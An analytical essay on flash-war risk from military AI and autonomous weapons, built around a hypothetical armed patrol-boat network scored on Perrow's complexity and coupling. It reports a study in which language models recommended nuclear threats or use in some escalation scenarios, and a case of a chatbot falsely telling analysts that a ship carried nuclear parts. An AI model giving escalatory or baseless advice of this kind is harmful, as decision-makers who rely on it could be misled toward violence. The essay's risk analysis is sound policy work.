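Jensen and colleagues tested eight models on 151 nuclear policy scenarios, posing each version of a scenario five times and collecting about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, 8 to 23 percent of answers were to threaten or use nuclear weapons, depending on the model. All five answers agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. An army that tested such a model once could therefore get a different answer in a crisis, so even the army would not fully know the model's rules. However, the researchers used a setting that lets answers vary, and a stricter one might make them more consistent.

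Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. A government that tested a model as its own adviser could therefore misjudge how the same model would advise an opponent. But each answer ended the exercise and no opponent responded, so the study measures how one side might act, not how the two sides would react to each other.

### The case against expecting a flash war

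Nobody has documented a flash war between states. Sceptics also have good reasons to think that governments would avoid one.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that many warnings assume states will act against their obvious interest in having weapons that work and that they control. Militaries test their systems, and doubts about whether they can fully test artificial intelligence have already slowed its adoption in the American military. Leaders also dislike giving up the choice of whether to escalate. Better sensors and faster analysis could give them more time to think by detecting an attack sooner or exposing a false alarm.

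CSIS also argues, less convincingly, that software trained on past crises would have seen very few wars and so should rarely predict one. The Soviet system in 1983, though it did not learn from data in this way, reported an attack with its highest level of confidence. Scharre also points out that nobody knows what data before a surprise attack would look like, so nobody can properly check software meant to recognize one.

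Two real incidents described in The Forge offer sceptics better support. After Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in 2019, President Trump ordered a retaliatory strike, cancelled it less than an hour before it was due, and used cyberattacks instead. In February 2018 Israel shot down an Iranian drone that had entered its airspace from Syria, and bombed the base it came from. Syrian missiles then brought down an Israeli fighter, Israel struck Syrian air defences, and the exchange continued until Russia intervened. In both cases leaders had time to choose each step, and in the second Russia had time to step in, although The Forge calls that exchange uncontrolled escalation. The Forge also argues that governments take more risks with drones because no crew is in danger, and it may be right.

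A very fast exchange would also require both governments to automate their responses, because human delay on either side would slow every round.

The sceptics' case is strongest for nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that governments are unlikely to let machines decide on a launch, but that even so, miscalculation and machine speed could make people more likely to choose war. In conventional and cyber conflict, competition could make governments less cautious. Robert Work, a former American deputy defence secretary, asked how the United States would respond if its competitors used machines that made worse decisions but made them faster. Caution may also vary between states. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests that a state is more likely to take risks with automation if it doubts that it could retaliate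 after a nuclear attack, and says North Korea and perhaps Pakistan might be tempted.

The absence of a flash war so far is weak evidence that the risk is low, because few crises have involved highly automated forces on both sides. If there had been 20 such crises, each with an independent 14 percent chance of becoming a flash war, there would still be about a 5 percent chance that none of them did.

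Chance of no flash war in 20 crises: 0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05, or 5 percent

Even 20 peaceful outcomes would therefore barely rule out a risk that high at the usual 95 percent confidence level. If Scharre is right that such warfare is decades away, the historical record won't be able to settle the question for a long time.

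## One weapon classified at three boundaries

In this hypothetical example, a navy guards a harbour with an uncrewed patrol boat. Buoys mark a zone reaching two kilometres out from the harbour mouth, and the boat fires on any craft going faster than 30 knots inside it. The first round lands ahead of the craft as a warning. If the craft has not slowed after 15 seconds, the boat fires to hit. It carries four rounds, and someone has to reload it by hand. A supervisor on the quay can switch the boat off but doesn't approve its shots, so the boat is an autonomous weapon.

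Existing boats are close to this. UNIDIR's *Changing Tides in Maritime Warfare* (2025) counts 60 development programmes for uncrewed vessels in 17 countries, and almost half of the vessels it reviewed can carry weapons. *First-Ever Kill Of A Drone Boat By Another Drone Boat* (Altman and Ellis-Jones, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Ukraine claimed that one drone boat had destroyed another for the first time, using a machine gun.

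The example has two wider versions. In the network version, the navy connects 12 of these boats to each other and to coastal radars. The boats and radars share tracks, and software reassigns boats automatically. After a boat warns a craft, the software marks the craft's track "warned" so that other boats don't repeat the warning. Two supervisors in a distant control room watch all 12 boats on a map.

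In the two-sided version, a rival has 12 similar boats in a neighbouring zone. Each side's boats treat any shot fired within 300 metres of them as a hostile act and fire back at once.

### Scoring complexity

The tables score the boats on each trait in Perrow's lists. A score of 0 means linear or loosely coupled, 1 means in between, and 2 means complex or tightly coupled. The harm to be prevented is firing on someone who poses no threat.

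| Sign of complexity | Boat alone | Network | Both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated parts stand close together | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| One component serves several others | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Subsystems interconnect | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Few substitutes | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Feedback loops | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Controls interact | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Indirect readings | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Partial understanding | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Total out of 16 | 5 | 12 | 15 |

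Most of the single boat's points come from its radar. The radar has no substitute, is used for both steering and aiming, and measures another craft's speed but not its purpose. The boat gets one more point because fuel, ammunition and electronics share a small hull. The boat is otherwise simple, and its rules would fit on a page.

The network raises six scores. Suppose a speedboat enters the zone, gets a warning and leaves just as an ambulance launch speeds in. If the software merges their tracks, the nearest boat in the network will treat the launch as a craft that ignored a warning and immediately fire to hit it. This accident can happen with every boat following its instructions. It depends on a shared database, links between boats and a label used in place of direct observation, so those three scores rise to 2.

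Controls also interact, because the boat's own rules, the reassignment software and the supervisors can all direct the same boat. If a supervisor switches one boat off, the software may send another to the same false track. The feedback score rises to 1 because moving one boat leaves a gap that can cause the software to move another. Understanding gets worse because engineers who know the boat may not know how the software merges tracks. The substitutes score falls because another radar can now take over from a broken one. Closeness stays the same because a data link doesn't move anything closer together.

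Adding the rival navy to the system raises three more scores, because armed boats from both sides now operate near each other, fire from one side provokes fire from the other, and neither navy knows the other's rules. Four scores are already at the maximum of 2. The score for substitutes stays at 1 because neither navy's radars can replace the other's.

Warning shots are easy to misread. In June 2026 a Russian frigate fired warning shots near a British-flagged yacht in fog in the Channel. According to MarineLink's *Russian Frigate Fired Warning Shots to Avert Yacht Collision* (2026), Russia said the vessels were 150 metres apart, while a source familiar with the incident said about 457. The example's 300-metre rule would classify the shots as a hostile act at 150 metres but not at 457. Both governments had time to consider the circumstances, and they described the shots as an attempt to avoid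 a collision.

### Scoring coupling

| Sign of tight coupling | Boat alone | Network | Both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| The process cannot wait | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Steps follow a fixed order | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Only one method reaches the goal (here, stopping a mistaken attack) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Little slack in supplies, equipment or staff | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Buffers exist only where designers put them | 0 | 1 | 2 |
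| Substitutes are few and planned in advance | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Total out of 12 | 3 | 8 | 11 |

The single boat waits 15 seconds between its warning and its next shot. The network can remove that wait by marking a track "warned", and boats that return fire at once don't wait either. The order of steps scores 2 at all three boundaries because nobody can rearrange the steps during an attack. Staffing is thinner in the network, where two people watch 12 boats instead of one person watching one. The rival has its own supervisors, so including it doesn't change the staffing score further.

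The other three scores concern what people can do once something goes wrong. The supervisor on the quay can look at the craft, call it by radio or switch off the boat. Supervisors in the control room see only a map, and have to delete the false track as well as stop the boat. When a rival is involved, neither side can switch off the other's boats.

Ammunition doesn't fit Perrow's list well. Four rounds would normally count as little slack, because a factory with few supplies soon has to stop. But if the boat is firing at the wrong people, stopping limits the harm, so the table counts only staff in that row. If the harm to be prevented were an attacker reaching the harbour, four rounds would count as tight coupling. The single boat can fire at most three rounds to hit after its warning shot. The network can fire 47 after one shared warning shot, and the two sides together have 96 rounds.

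These totals put the boat by itself in the linear, loosely coupled cell of Perrow's chart and both wider versions in the complex, tightly coupled cell. Adding the scores gives every trait equal weight, which Perrow never proposed, and another analyst could reasonably change several of the scores. The network's coupling total is only two points above the midpoint, so its placement as tightly coupled is less secure than the rise in complexity from 5 to 12.

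### Adding a human approval step

Suppose the navy changes one thing about the network. An officer must now look at the boat's camera feed and approve every shot intended to hit, and the boat holds its fire until the officer answers.

Three coupling scores fall to 0 because the process can wait, the officer has another way to stop a mistake, and the camera can substitute for a bad track. The coupling total drops from 8 to 4, which moves the network to the complex, loosely coupled cell. Complexity stays at 12 because the same radars, boats and software still affect one another. The approval step adds another control, but the score for controls was already at its maximum.

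The delay lets a real attacker get closer. At 40 knots, a craft covers two kilometres in about 97 seconds. If the officer takes 60 seconds to decide, the attacker is only about 765 metres from the harbour when the boat may fire to hit.

虎嗅网's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese article that retells a CNN report, describes a near miss in the spring of 2026 in which an American military analyst used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship. The chatbot wrongly reported that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft were already in the air for a boarding operation when a senior analyst reread the report, found it baseless and had the operation cancelled. The account relies on unnamed sources, and the Pentagon declined to comment on it. If the account is accurate, the human check worked because someone examined the evidence, after several people had apparently accepted the report.

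Approval adds much less slack if the officer simply trusts the machine. Scharre (2019), in *Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, describes an experiment in which people followed a robot the wrong way through a smoke-filled building, even after hearing that it was broken.

This step would also do little to change the interaction with the rival, because the boats would still fire warning shots automatically and the rival's boats would still treat them as hostile. The officer would have to approve warning shots as well to break that loop.

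### A procedure for choosing the boundary

An analyst could choose the boundary for a real weapon in four steps.

1. Name the harm to be prevented.
2. List what could cause that harm and what the harm could set off, then do the same for each item on the list. Continue until the loops close, meaning that each path returns to something already listed, dies out, or becomes slow enough for people to step in easily.
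3. Rate the system, widen the boundary and rate it again. Stop when adding more no longer changes the result.
4. Report the rating at more than one boundary, with the reasons for each score.

This procedure mainly follows one of the four boundary rules, the strength of interactions. Who controls each part matters later, when choosing remedies.

For the patrol boat, the second step would begin with a wrong shot. A false track could cause the shot, so the analyst would trace the track back to the shared database and the other boats. The shot could also provoke the rival's boats, whose reply would provoke the navy's own, creating a feedback loop. A diplomatic protest might follow within days, but an analyst interested in the first ten minutes could leave it out.

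An analyst can stop too early at the third step. Adding only the rival's radars would change little, because radars don't shoot, and adding its boats without their rules for returning fire would leave out the reaction. The analyst therefore has to add the whole loop at once, including the radars, the boats and their rules for returning fire. Scores that have reached their maximum can't rise further even if the danger grows, so it helps to compare the worst possible damage as well, which here increases from 47 rounds to 96.

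In the fourth step, the analyst might report the boat as "linear and loosely coupled alone, complex and tightly coupled in the network, and more so with the rival". An official who saw only the first rating might approve the whole project, while one who saw only the third might cancel a useful boat. With all three, officials can see that most of the added danger comes from the connections and consider buying the boat without them.

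### Does everything look dangerous from far enough away?

A critic could object that each wider boundary takes in more interactions, so an analyst who keeps widening the boundary will eventually rate every weapon as complex and tightly coupled. The rating would then be useless for telling weapons apart.

Some additions to the system don't change its rating. The shipyard, the fuel supplier and the navy's pension office all have some connection to the patrol boat, but none is likely to cause or stop a wrong shot within ten minutes. Other additions lower the rating, as including the approving officer did for coupling.

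Some devices stay safe at every boundary. Suppose the navy replaces the boat with a floating barrier that rises when a fast craft approaches, and the rival installs one too. A network could raise several barriers by mistake, and a craft might hit one. But one side's barrier doesn't cause the other's to rise, so including the rival adds no new feedback loop.

The objection is right about comparisons across different boundaries. A patrol boat rated together with its rival will usually get a worse rating than a missile rated alone, but this difference is weak evidence of which is more dangerous. An analyst should compare the two using the same kind of boundary and the same harm.

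The procedure can also produce a large system. If a third navy sends similar boats into the same waters, its shots could provoke either side, so the analyst would have to include it. In a crowded strait, the boundary may have to be very wide.

### Limits on the weapon and the network

A remedy works only if it acts on the interaction that causes the harm and somebody has the authority to apply it. In *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow writes that the hundreds of remedial steps taken after the 1994 Black Hawk shootdown were largely irrelevant.

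The navy can limit the boat's ammunition and firing area without anyone else's agreement. Carrying two rounds instead of four would cut the maximum number of rounds fired to hit from three to one for the boat alone, and from 47 to 23 across the network. The navy could also program the boat never to fire outside its own buoys, even if the network sends it elsewhere. That limit would still hold if the shared software failed. But two rounds may not stop several attackers, and an attacker could wait just outside the buoys.

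The most useful change to the network would probably be making each boat give its own warning. This would restore the 15-second wait, which would have given the ambulance launch a chance to slow down. The navy could also require a manual handoff, in which a person checks the original radar data before one boat takes over a target from another.

Separating the data would limit how far an error spreads. If the navy divided its 12 boats into three groups of four, each with its own track database, a false track could reach 16 rounds instead of 48. But groups that share no tracks may miss an attacker moving between them. They also remain exposed to common-mode failures, because all the boats use the same software.

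Scharre argues that states need to build their own circuit breakers because war, unlike financial markets, has no regulator to impose them. His example of what can happen at machine speed is Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $460 million in 45 minutes to its own runaway program. A cap on losses could have stopped the program much sooner. The navy could similarly have the whole network stop after any two shots until an officer restarts it. This would leave the harbour exposed while the boats were stopped, so the navy might want a crewed vessel nearby.

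### Agreements between opponents

Either navy can begin by deleting the rule that a nearby warning shot is a hostile act. Leaders may not want to follow such a rule when a shot is actually fired. Scharre recalls that during the Cuban Missile Crisis, American leaders had decided to attack if the Soviets shot down a reconnaissance plane over Cuba, but changed their minds when it happened. Software would have carried out the original decision. Without the rule, however, a navy's boats may be slower to respond to a real attack.

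Opponents can also agree on rules. The best-known precedent is the Incidents at Sea agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972 after their ships bumped each other and their aircraft made threatening passes. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the agreement banned simulated attacks and introduced standard signals, and the two sides continued to meet to discuss violations. Twelve NATO members eventually signed such agreements with Moscow, according to the European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union*.

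CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) credits the 1972 agreement with making collisions and near-collisions fewer and less severe, though improving relations at the time may also have helped. The agreement did not stop Soviet warships from deliberately pushing against American ones in the 1980s. Agreements between India and China likewise failed to prevent deadly border clashes that began in 2020. CNAS thinks the limits on weapons in those agreements may still have reduced deaths, because the troops fought with fists and clubs.

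An old dispute about the 1972 agreement matters more for uncrewed boats. The Soviets wanted fixed minimum distances between ships, while the US Navy preferred general rules of conduct. A captain can use judgment to follow a general rule, but software needs a more exact one, such as the 300 metres in the example. Fixed distances therefore seem to suit automated boats better, even though a hostile navy could stay just outside them and provoke the other side legally.

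CNAS proposes several rules for uncrewed vessels and aircraft, including exclusion zones for armed ones, working radio frequencies and a signal that the operator has lost control. It recommends focusing on behaviour that the other side can check. Each navy can see where the other's boats are and how they are marked, but cannot easily check how their software will respond to a shot. The two navies in the example would find a promise to keep their zones five kilometres apart easier to trust than a promise to ignore warning shots. Keeping the zones apart would also break the loop, as long as the boats stayed in them. CNAS would let either side suspend most of the rules at any time, which makes the rules easier to accept but less dependable in a crisis.

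Other agreements cover parts of the problem. The European Leadership Network's *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro Atlantic Area Annex* (2016) quotes a US-Russian provision under which either side may notify the other if it detects harmful interference with its command networks. The notified side must end the interference if it is responsible. This could help if one navy accidentally jammed the other's boats. The code for autonomous ships described in IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* took effect in July 2026, but it would not help because it is voluntary and applies to cargo ships. Baker (2025) doubts that maritime law alone can consistently deter aggressive use of uncrewed vessels.

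Hotlines are useful only if people have time to call. If the two sides in the example take turns firing and each reply takes five seconds, they will fire all 96 rounds in eight minutes.

Time to fire every round: 96 × 5 = 480 seconds, or 8 minutes

A call that takes ten minutes to arrange would come too late to stop this exchange, but it could persuade both navies not to reload. Limited ammunition and a hotline therefore work better together than either does alone.

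In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to create a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). Lonergan (2026) notes in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that the arrangement has no enforcement or verification and is best understood as a way to build confidence. Two days after the announcement, 虎嗅网 described the channel as still a concept, with no agreement on who decides which incidents are serious enough to report. For the patrol boats, the two navies would need to agree in advance whether one stray warning shot is serious enough to report.

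According to the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, Presidents Trump and Xi went further in November and agreed that neither country should start a major military operation unless a person takes part in the decision (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A patrol boat's warning shot is hardly a major operation, so both countries could keep this agreement and still let their boats start shooting at each other without a person deciding.
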